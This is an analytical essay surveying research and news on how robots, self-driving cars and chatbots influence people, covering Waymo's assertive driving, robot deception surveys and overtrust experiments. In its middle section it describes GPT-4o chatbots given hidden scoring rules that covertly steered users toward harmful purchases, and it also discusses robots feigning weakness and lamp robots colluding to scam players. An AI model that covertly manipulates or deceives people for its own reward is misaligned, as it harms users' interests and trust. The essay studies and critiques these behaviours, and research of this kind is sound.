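To choose the punishment, the software looks for the plan that earns the car the most while keeping the person's earnings at or below a cap θ, assuming the person responds as well as they can. Cooper and colleagues set θ at 2 cents. Without the cap, the software would be an ordinary Stackelberg planner, and the car's best plan would be to take the bridge first every time, whoever has the right of way. The harshest punishment, blocking the bridge for ever, would also have kept the car from earning its own reward.

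In the simplified version of the game that the software solved, people earned around 12 cents if they crossed first and 10 if they waited. Pushing in gained them about 2 cents but cost them at least 8 in the next round. In the first group, all 16 people who pushed in once did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 in the second group, which faced punishment (p = 0.0016).

The car also honked while someone was pushing in and throughout the round in which it punished them. Cooper and colleagues say that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was behaving that way. The horn signalled the rule, and the blocked bridge gave people a reason to follow it. Because the two always came together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Comments in the exit survey suggest that the lost money mattered most.

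Eighty-five per cent of the people who faced punishment called the car's driving fair, not significantly different from the 91 per cent who said this about the submissive car. Of those who faced punishment, 73 per cent called their own driving fair, compared with 32 per cent of those who met the submissive car. Blocking a bridge is coercive, but people could avoid being blocked by respecting the right of way, and they could work out the rule after one round.

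The submissive car quickly lost its influence over people, but the punishing car gained influence as people learned what it would do. Sagheb and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that robots quickly lose their influence, which fits the submissive car but not the punishing one. Whereas the drone relied on uncertainty, the punishing car kept its influence by being predictable. Its behaviour depended on how the person behaved, so knowing the rule gave them a reason to comply.

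This method may not transfer easily to real roads. In the experiment, when someone pushed in, the car punished that same person in the next round, with no other traffic present. A real car would need to recognise drivers it had met before, or it would punish strangers, and blocking a road would also delay the traffic behind.

### Limits on when a robot may push

Better measurements of how drivers respond could make planners that try to influence drivers more accurate. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, fitted a simple linear model to data from a driving simulator. People accelerated and braked in significantly different ways depending on whether a self-driving car yielded, refused to yield or responded to what they did. A planner could use such a model instead of assuming a best response, but the model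 would need updating for drivers who meet the same car regularly, since their responses may change.

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes a car that tries to influence a driver's intention as well as respond to it. In a simulated intersection, the car influenced the other driver without compromising safety. The word "persuasive" overstates this effect, because a driver may give way to a car that moves forward without being convinced that it should go first.

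*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a robot that may influence people only while it could still avoid a collision. To check this, its software predicts a range of likely reactions to the robot's plan and assumes the worst one. This is more cautious than relying on the most likely reaction, but less cautious than preparing for anything a person could physically do.

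They tested it in 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot arm and a human arm each reached for one of two mugs or two bottles.

| Robot's planner | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Prepares for any possible reaction | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts the person but ignores its influence on them | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
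| Influences the person only with a safe way out | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The robot with the new planner finished about 0.7 seconds sooner than the most cautious one, with five more collisions per 1,000 trials. Pandya and colleagues regard that as a small loss of safety, though whether it is small would depend on how hard the arms hit. The trials used only a simulated person, who was programmed to choose a different kind of object from the robot's and was therefore unusually easy to influence.

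The robot is also the one that has the safe way out. If it reaches first for the mug that someone wanted and they settle for a bottle, this is a complete success by the planner's measure. To protect the person's choice as well as their physical safety, a designer could add a second limit that lets the robot try to influence someone only if they would lose little by ignoring the attempt. Backing up at a junction would usually meet this condition, but merging just in front of someone would not.

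## Surveys and experiments on how people judge a robot's influence

Measurements of driving can show that a car changed what someone did, but not whether that person noticed or would have objected. Researchers have studied those questions by describing deceptive robots to people, staging encounters with robots that give bad advice, and giving conversational AI agents hidden aims.

### Three deceptions on paper

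Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, recruited 498 people online and gave each of them one of three short stories to read. Each story illustrated one of Danaher's three kinds of deception. In the first, a care robot tells an elderly woman that her dead husband is alive. In the second, a robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly records people. In the third, a robot in a home goods shop claims to be in pain while it helps an employee move something heavy.

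| | Lie to Maria | Secret recording | Claim of pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to +100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Readers who gave one of the common justifications | 98 | 38 | 45 |
| Readers who said nothing could justify it | 10 | 58 | 38 |
| Readers who said nobody but the robot was deceptive | 132 | 32 | 123 |

Readers found the lie and the claim of pain about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the claim. Of those who justified the lie, 64 said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared Maria's feelings. People may have been more likely to give such answers because they were asked how they would justify what the robot did.

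The ranking may have little to do with Danaher's categories. The study used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories also differ in who benefits. The lie comforts the person who hears it, the recording serves the owner of the house, and the claim of pain leaves another employee with the robot's share of the lifting. Adding stories about a hidden camera that watches for falls in Maria's home and a robot that lies about the weather to sell umbrellas would help show whether people are judging the kind of deception or who benefits from it. Rosero and colleagues recommend writing several stories for each kind.

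The robot in the shop is most like the robot that brings one plate when it could bring two, because each makes itself look less fit for work than it is, and a person does the work instead. Anita tells the robot to stop and has a co-worker take its place. Rosero and colleagues suggest that readers may have found the robot's behaviour manipulative, but they asked readers only about deception and approval.

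Some readers may have been judging a behaviour other than the deceptive one. When the researchers asked which behaviour they had in mind, only 60 to 72 per cent, depending on the story, explicitly named the deceptive one.

### Who gets the blame

Rosero and colleagues also asked whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive. For the secret recording, 111 people named the owner or manager of the property and only 16 named the programmer or creator. The paper's abstract attributes this deception to "the designers", which doesn't fit those counts.

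Readers mentioned programmers and developers most often, 36 times, in their answers about the lie to Maria. This was the only deception they approved of on average, so naming a developer did not necessarily mean condemning one. Many people who described a robot as merely programmed didn't accuse anybody. Among readers of the pain story who said this, 62 per cent named no other deceiver.

This matters when bluffing raises a robot's score and the robot learns to do it. Its owner may profit without having asked for the bluff, and its developers may not have foreseen it. Rosero and colleagues describe research by Gratch and Fast in which students received harsh feedback while studying for an exam. The students blamed a program less than they blamed an avatar they believed a person was controlling live. People who act through a machine may escape some of the blame they would get for acting directly.

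Formal consent doesn't necessarily prevent anger either. Rosero and colleagues recount how Roomba vacuum cleaners that iRobot was testing in homes photographed people, including some on the toilet, and the pictures later leaked onto social media. iRobot said the people pictured had accepted this in user agreements.

### Approving of a lie told to somebody else

The survey's respondents read about the deception and so knew about it from the beginning. Maria doesn't know, and she couldn't approve of the lie without learning that her husband is dead. The survey therefore measures what bystanders will accept on another person's behalf, but not whether people would recognise a deception aimed at them or how they would feel on finding out.

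Readers also had no history with the robot and nothing at stake. In AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), Rosero calls such surveys a cheap way to get baseline findings that later experiments may confirm or dispute. Rosero expects encounters with real or simulated robots to give more insight.

### Two lamps and a card game

Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025), in *Scammed By Robots*, staged such an encounter at Reichman University in Israel. Forty-eight people played ten rounds of Find the Lady, betting on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. They played for chocolate coins against a "Dealer" robot, while an "Advisor" robot pressed a button to recommend a card. Both robots looked like desk lamps and communicated only by gesture. A researcher controlled them from another room.

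The Advisor was right every time for half of the players. For the other 24, it was right nine times and then wrong in the last round, a double-or-nothing bet in which they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned toward each other and bobbed up and down in celebration.

The researchers avoided asking directly about cheating, so that players could decide for themselves that the Advisor had made an error. In interviews afterwards, 18 of the 24 losing players brought up the robots' intentions. Two thought the Advisor had made a mistake, and sixteen thought the robots had worked together to deceive them. "It was their plan all along," one said. None of the winning players discussed intentions.

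Since nobody had prompted the players, 16 out of 24 is probably a minimum for how many suspected a plot. This count is stronger evidence of spontaneous suspicion than the comments about the deceptive robot arm, which were answers to direct questions. But the celebration made the plot hard to miss. A robot that was trying to keep someone's trust would have drooped in disappointment, as the Advisor did in earlier rounds when a player ignored its advice and lost.

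The control group doesn't show which part of the ending made people suspicious, because its players received good advice, won their bets and also saw no joint celebration. A third group could have received the same bad advice from an Advisor that then looked disappointed. If those players had mostly described the advice as a mistake, the celebration would explain the accusations; if they had also felt cheated, losing everything on a trusted robot's advice would be enough to explain them.

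The losing players rated the Advisor as less competent, even though they thought it had carried out a successful scam. Heimann Saadon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people thought cheating robots were more intelligent, and suggest that in this case anger outweighed any admiration. Some players may also have rated the robot lower simply because it was wrong.

The losing players also placed the two robots closer together in a diagram of their relationships and rated the Advisor as less warm. The evidence for both results is weaker than the paper's reported p-value of 0.05 suggests, because the test statistics give p-values of about 0.06 and 0.08 in a two-sided test.

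Attitudes to robots in general differed more clearly. The losing players were more negative on all three parts of a standard questionnaire, and 15 of the 20 who talked about robots in general were negative about them, compared with one of 22 in the other group. The researchers warn that this effect may fade once people calm down.

Nearly all the players followed the Advisor's advice, and only one in each group tested it. The bad advice came in the last round, so the players could not act on their suspicion. Another round would have shown whether people who say they will trust robots less actually ignore the next recommendation.

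### Following a robot toward a fire

In another experiment, nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger in virtual reality after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. The study, led by the University of California, Merced, appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. A Korean news report, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), gives more details.

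About 300 students wore headsets and toured a simulated building with a robot before a fire or a shooting broke out. A device around the neck gave off a smoke smell, and a heater blew warm air. The robot took two wrong turns before the emergency and admitted both. When the emergency began, it told people to follow it, and 59 per cent walked past safe exits or hiding places toward the flames or gunfire. Sixty-nine per cent of people followed a humanoid robot, compared with 49 per cent for a less human-looking one.

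In a comparison condition, the robot shut down when the emergency started. Everyone in that condition escaped or hid, so people evidently took the danger seriously and could find safety.

They might still have followed the robot because they thought the experiment required it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, describe an earlier version of the test and how they tried to prevent this. In a first, peaceful building, the robot reminds people that they may go anywhere, then follows them for two minutes while they explore. It also explains that they can leave through any exit they see. These steps make mere obedience less likely, though someone who has agreed to test a robot guide may still feel they ought to follow it.

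### Excess trust without manipulation

Holbrook and colleagues define *overtrust* as underestimating how much harm a robot's recommendation could do, how likely the recommendation is to be wrong, or both. This is an error in the person's judgement, and it can occur even when the robot is sincere. For example, a robot guide with an outdated map might lead people into a fire while trying to evacuate them.

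Manipulation depends on how the robot's actions came about. Under the definition of Sagheb and colleagues, even plain influence has to raise the robot's reward. The guide robot gained nothing when people walked toward the flames, so its effect on them was neither influence nor manipulation in this sense. The researchers deceived the students about the purpose of the study, but this gave the robot no incentive to mislead them. Manipulation can also occur without excess trust. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, a robot exploited people who distrusted it by giving them advice it expected them to defy.

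A robot can also change people's minds without having any aim. In UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), about two-thirds of people making simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though the researchers had told them it could be wrong. The robot's advice was random, so it couldn't have been steering anyone toward a particular outcome. The related paper, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reports that the effect was stronger among people who thought the robot was relatively intelligent.

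The students in the burning building had seen evidence that their guide was incompetent, but none that it was insincere. The trusting person in Losey and Sadigh's model makes a different mistake, taking every action as sincere. Someone might be quick to abandon a robot that gets lost and still never suspect that a robot is pretending to be weak. So we can't use the 59 per cent figure to estimate how many people would fall for the one-plate bluff. It does suggest that, in an emergency, many people would follow a robot with a harmful aim.

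It is less certain how far these results apply outside virtual reality. *The Development of Overtrust* reports that people in a real building with artificial smoke followed a robot that had just performed badly, whereas people in earlier virtual studies by the same researchers had not, perhaps because the simulations didn't feel dangerous. More recently, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found similar exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot across matched real and virtual evacuations.

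Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. Their robot was making conversation, whereas the UC Merced robot was offering a way out of a fire. People who are frightened and have little time to think may follow a robot even if they are wary of it.

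### Agents with hidden incentives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent's hidden aim makes people worse off by comparing similar agents with and without one. The study used 233 participants and three chatbots, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral chatbot had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for getting the user to favour a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same rule plus a list of manipulative tactics drawn from psychology.

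Each person considered three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation described what the user needed and gave four options. The researchers had designed one option to be best and the other three to be harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the user's budget and needs, and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees. People rated all four options out of ten, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

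| | Neutral | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Purchases* | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| *Emotional problems* | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
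| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the chatbot helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The neutral chatbot is essential to this result, because people sometimes moved toward harmful purchases after talking to it too. Without that comparison, a reader might blame the hidden incentive for all of the 61 per cent. The incentive seems to account for roughly half of it. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot and 62.3 per cent for the one with only a hidden incentive. The gap is therefore somewhere between 26 and 33 percentage points.)

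The ratings are self-reports, but people report what they prefer rather than what influenced them. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot steered them will still give a different rating afterwards, and comparing that change with the neutral group's shows how much of it to attribute to the hidden aim. Most people who talked to the manipulative chatbots called them helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed most of the harm.

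Few people volunteered that they had noticed an ulterior motive, but the researchers hadn't asked about one, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention. The chatbot with a list of tactics aroused more suspicion about purchases than the one without, yet it moved about as many people toward harmful options. Group averages can't show whether the people who noticed a motive were the ones who resisted.

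Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence users, even without a list of tactics. They go further and call this a warning about agents that nobody explicitly designed to manipulate. But their simpler chatbot, unlike the plate robot, was instructed to covertly influence the user's preferences.

"Harm" here means choosing an option that the researchers had labelled harmful for an imaginary customer. The purchases and conflicts with friends were hypothetical. People may take less care over an imaginary customer's budget than over their own, which could make them easier to sway.

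### An equivalent test of robot movement

The plate-carrying game would suit a similar experiment because each player's reward is already defined. If participants earned a dollar per point, a successful bluff would cost them $2. Harm could then be measured as the money they lose compared with what people earn beside a neutral robot, so researchers would not have to decide which option counts as harmful.

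The robots should look alike, have the same strength and use the same model of the person. They would differ in what they are built to maximise:

| Robot | What it maximises | How it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The participant's earnings | Predicts how its actions will change the participant's belief |
| Hidden incentive | Plates on the table, minus its own effort | Predicts how its actions will change the participant's belief |
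| Hidden incentive, no influence | Plates on the table, minus its own effort | Ignores any effect on the participant's belief |

The last robot is there because a robot with its own interests could leave people worse off without trying to influence them. If participants earn less with the robot that predicts their beliefs than with the one that ignores their beliefs, the difference comes from the first robot's planning around those beliefs.

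Before and after the first trip, participants would say how likely it is that the robot can easily carry two plates, and how many plates they plan to fetch themselves. Since the researchers know the robot's real effort weight, they could check whether its action made the belief more or less accurate. They could treat false beliefs and lost earnings as separate results, because an openly self-serving move can cost people money without misleading them.

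Repeatedly asking participants about the robot's ability might make them suspicious, so some should play without being asked. Another group should learn beforehand how the robot scores points. This group would approximate the suspicious comparison group that Losey and Sadigh's standard of exploitation requires.

Interviews should come last and start with open questions like those Heimann Saadon and colleagues used. The researchers could then reveal the robot's objective and ask whether the participant minds. Unlike Maria, participants who have been told the objective can give an informed opinion of what the robot did to them.

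Movement is harder to study than conversation in that people quickly learn to see through a repeated feint. Sabour and colleagues could use three situations per person, but a study of movement may get only one clean observation from each participant. If a hidden incentive had as large an effect on plates as it did on purchases, about 35 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An effect half that size would require about 140 per group.

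## Observations of self-driving cars and delivery robots in public

Researchers study self-driving cars and delivery robots in public by filming people's encounters with them or walking alongside the robots. They don't assign people to conditions, but the people they observe have real journeys to finish, can get hurt, may meet the same kind of vehicle every day, and never agreed to take part in a study. Cheon and Shin (2026) studied delivery robots on crowded city streets this way in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*. They point out that earlier field studies often used prototypes in controlled settings or robots that a hidden person was steering.

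### Eleven seconds at the kerb

For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed from the back seats of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the encounters. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on. It stops right next to them anyway, for 11 seconds. The family then starts to cross, but the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The car's passenger opens a window to apologise, saying, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

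The family had good reason to think the car was giving way. A human driver who stops beside people waiting to cross, and stays put when they wave, is almost certainly letting them go first. Software may stop a car for other reasons. This car may have stopped because people so close to the road might step out, and moved off because they hadn't done so for 11 seconds. If so, the car and the family stopped waiting at about the same time.

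The stop gave the family a false belief, and acting on that belief put them in danger. But the car gained nothing and was delayed, so it seems to have misled them by accident, like the arm that swings wide to avoid a vase.

Brown has filmed similar trouble at American four-way junctions, where drivers go in order of arrival. According to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), self-driving cars stop there and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they set off at the same time as another car and stop again, so the other driver can't tell what they are doing. Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses, argues that stopping isn't always safe, because appearing uncertain can cause problems. If people are making space for a vehicle, Pelikan says, it should accelerate quickly.

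Footage like this shows what a car did and how people reacted within a second or two, but not how common such problems are, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload. The technology also varies between collections. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* reports that Brown's earlier set of 93 videos mostly showed Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a human driver.

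### Robotaxis that wait less

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Bonus*, a talk at a design conference, Powell (2025), who heads Waymo's user-experience team, recalls that the cars were very cautious when they first came to San Francisco and often waited too long. At four-way stops they now "nudge forward" to show that they are about to take their turn. Powell calls this legible motion and explains it with the example of a robot arm reaching for one of two drinks, so the concept has carried over from laboratory robots to cars largely unchanged.

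A stationary car can't signal this way, so at stop signs a display on the roof shows pedestrians that the car has detected them and that they can cross. Such a display might have helped the family at the kerb, as long as the car then stayed still.

In 2025, journalists began to report that Waymo's cars were driving less politely. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) summarised the San Francisco Chronicle's reporting. Bindley (2025) described the changes for the Wall Street Journal in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* and gave further details in an NPR interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025).

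| Situation | Earlier behaviour | Behaviour reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-way stop | Let the other driver go if they arrived together | More likely to go if it arrives first |
| Pedestrian nearly across the road | Waited | Starts rolling |
| Delivery truck blocking the lane | Waited behind it | Crosses the double yellow line to get past |

Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Margines, another product director, told the Chronicle that being assertive makes a car "more predictable", because it does what people expect of other drivers. Waymo's data also suggested that the change had made the cars safer, though SFist hadn't seen the data.

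Margines' argument counts against interpreting the change as manipulation. In Sagheb and colleagues' simulator study, people found the car that kept holding them back the hardest to predict.

But people also base their expectations on how these particular cars have driven recently. Bindley interviewed a man who was in a crosswalk and had just passed the front of a Waymo when it started to accelerate. He was "taken off guard" and guessed, correctly, that the company had changed the programming. A software update can change how a whole fleet drives without changing how the cars look. People who had learned from experience that these cars always wait would then be wrong, even though no car had made a misleading movement.

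Bindley also describes a Waymo that pulled away from a four-way stop with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* calls this "piggybacking" and considers it for self-driving cars because it breaks a rule but improves the flow of traffic. Piggybacking puts little extra pressure on anyone, since the car alongside is already holding up the cross traffic.

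### What people and regulators have complained about

Some complaints are older than the reports of assertive driving. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't stop when he tried to use a marked crosswalk. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* reports that Waymo conceded it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians. So a complaint from 2025 or 2026 doesn't prove that the newer software caused the problem.

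The most serious dispute has been over school buses. American drivers must stop while a bus is letting children on or off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Austin's largest school district reported at least 19 violations, and at least four more after Waymo had updated its software, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to keep away from schools at the start and end of the day, and Waymo refused.

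Experts told The Verge that the violations were concerning given Waymo's wish for assertive cars. One of them, Cummings, suspected a different cause, a shift toward *end-to-end learning*, in which a single model trained on human driving replaces separate modules that have explicit safety rules. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (2026) quotes Waymo's explanation that a car could yield to a bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. That resembles what happened to the family at the kerb. A child who sees a car stop for the bus will probably think it is safe to cross.

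In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. We can learn little about signalling from this collision because, according to Waymo's account in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and so had hardly any chance to read the car's movement.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. California has since let police issue citations to the operators of driverless cars, which they couldn't do when officers stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025.

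In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one of the incidents behind the ban, in which a car tried to pass a rolling road block, where a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Most drivers work out what this means even if they have never seen it before. Waymo also recalled its software because of trouble at junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. Regulators worried that the cars misread people's signals, and did not allege that the cars sent misleading ones.

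### Edging forward to make others stop

Suppose a Waymo edges forward at a four-way stop. It may have arrived first and be accurately signalling that it is about to go. Or the other car may have arrived first, and the Waymo may be edging forward only because its software predicts that the other driver will stop in response.

These two cases can look the same on film. If the other driver stops, the Waymo goes, as its movement suggested it would. If the other driver keeps coming, the Waymo has to brake in either case. An arm that feints toward the wrong cup reveals the feint when it turns, but a car that successfully bluffs its way across a junction ends up doing what its movement signalled.

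The order of arrival is some help because anyone with a camera can record it. A researcher could count how often self-driving cars edge forward when someone else has the right of way, and compare this with human drivers at the same junction. A high count would show that the cars push in, but not whether the software was relying on people to give way or had wrongly identified who arrived first. This method wouldn't work when two cars arrive together.

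A false signal doesn't prove a bluff. NPR (2024) reported that a Waymo in San Francisco signalled a left turn and then didn't turn. The passenger remarked that human drivers do this all the time. A change of route would explain the signal as well as a bluff would, and it gave the car no obvious advantage, though an oncoming driver might have taken it for a trick.

Powell says Waymo looks at recordings to see whether its roof display changes pedestrians' behaviour as intended. Any responsible designer would do this, because a signal that people misunderstand could get them killed. A company could also use the same recordings to learn which movements are best at getting other people to stop.

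### Who makes room for a delivery robot

Small robots that carry food and parcels along pavements can't put the same pressure on people, but people still make room for them. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, conclude from video recordings that people on the street do practical work that in effect grants the robots passage. Most responses are easy to miss, ranging from what they call "subtle fleeting interactions" to virtually ignoring the robot. Marohn recorded 25 observations of pedestrians in West Hollywood, noting whether they veered, stopped or changed speed near a delivery robot, and regards the findings as preliminary.

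People also yield to larger vehicles that send no signal. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) reviewed eight hours of video from a self-driving shuttle in the Swiss town of Sion and found 35 cases of pedestrians stopping at the side to let it pass. The shuttle had no display to announce its movements, but one street on its route was 2.40 metres wide and the shuttle was 2.11, so a person coming the other way had to wait at the end. In many cases the employee on board waved or smiled to thank them, but a robot with no one on board can get the same favour without thanking anyone.

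*Walking with Robots* (2026) cites a study of Tallinn in which passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in snow. The study's researchers argued that the robots' *kawaii* (cute) quality encourages people to help. That is plausible, but nobody compared these robots with ones that weren't cute in the same conditions, and people might also help because the robot is in the way. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) mentions an American city where some people helped stuck robots and others ignored them.

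Designers have started to invite such help. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes that robots ask for it playfully. If the robot really is stuck, the request is honest, but it still raises the objection that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues call exogeneity, because a passer-by does unpaid work for a delivery company. If the robot acted helpless when it could have reversed out by itself, the request would be closer to the one-plate bluff, and a bystander would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

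Making room for robots is harder for some people than for others. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* warns that delivery robots may obstruct pavements for people with mobility disabilities, who can't always step around them. Pelikan, quoted by Linköping University (2024), expects more conflict where people have not chosen to have robots around them.

### The records that could settle it

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a robotaxi or delivery robot in ordinary use deliberately misled people by the way it moved. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a successful bluff looks like ordinary driving and the companies hold the records that would reveal one.

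Operators mostly publish data about crashes. Waymo (2026) reports 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, in an analysis covering more than 220 million miles. This matters a great deal for safety, but the figure does not include pedestrians who jump back onto the kerb unhurt. IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, notes that other operators release little or no information even about how far their cars drive. Arizona legislators proposed a bill requiring companies to report near-misses, but it failed. The bill would not have covered cases where a driver gave up their turn in good time because a car had bluffed.

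To identify manipulation, an investigator would need to know what the software's objective rewards, especially whether a car scores more when other people slow down or wait. They would also need a log of each encounter showing which movements the software evaluated, what it predicted people would do after each one, and how it scored each movement. If edging forward scored highest only because the software predicted that a driver with the right of way would stop, the car was putting pressure on that driver. If the software also planned to yield to a driver who kept coming, the movement made the car look more committed to going than it was.

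A company could not tell from the logs what people would have done otherwise. It could find out by giving an update to half of its cars and comparing how often other drivers brake, or pedestrians step back, around each group on the same streets. It would have to record these disruptions to other people as carefully as it records its passengers' journey times.

End-to-end learning would make the investigation harder. A model trained on human driving might copy the way people bluff at junctions without calculating what anyone will believe, so there might be no separate prediction to inspect. An investigator could instead replay a recorded junction through the model many times, changing only how willing the other driver seems to give way, and see whether the car edges forward more often when that driver seems more willing.
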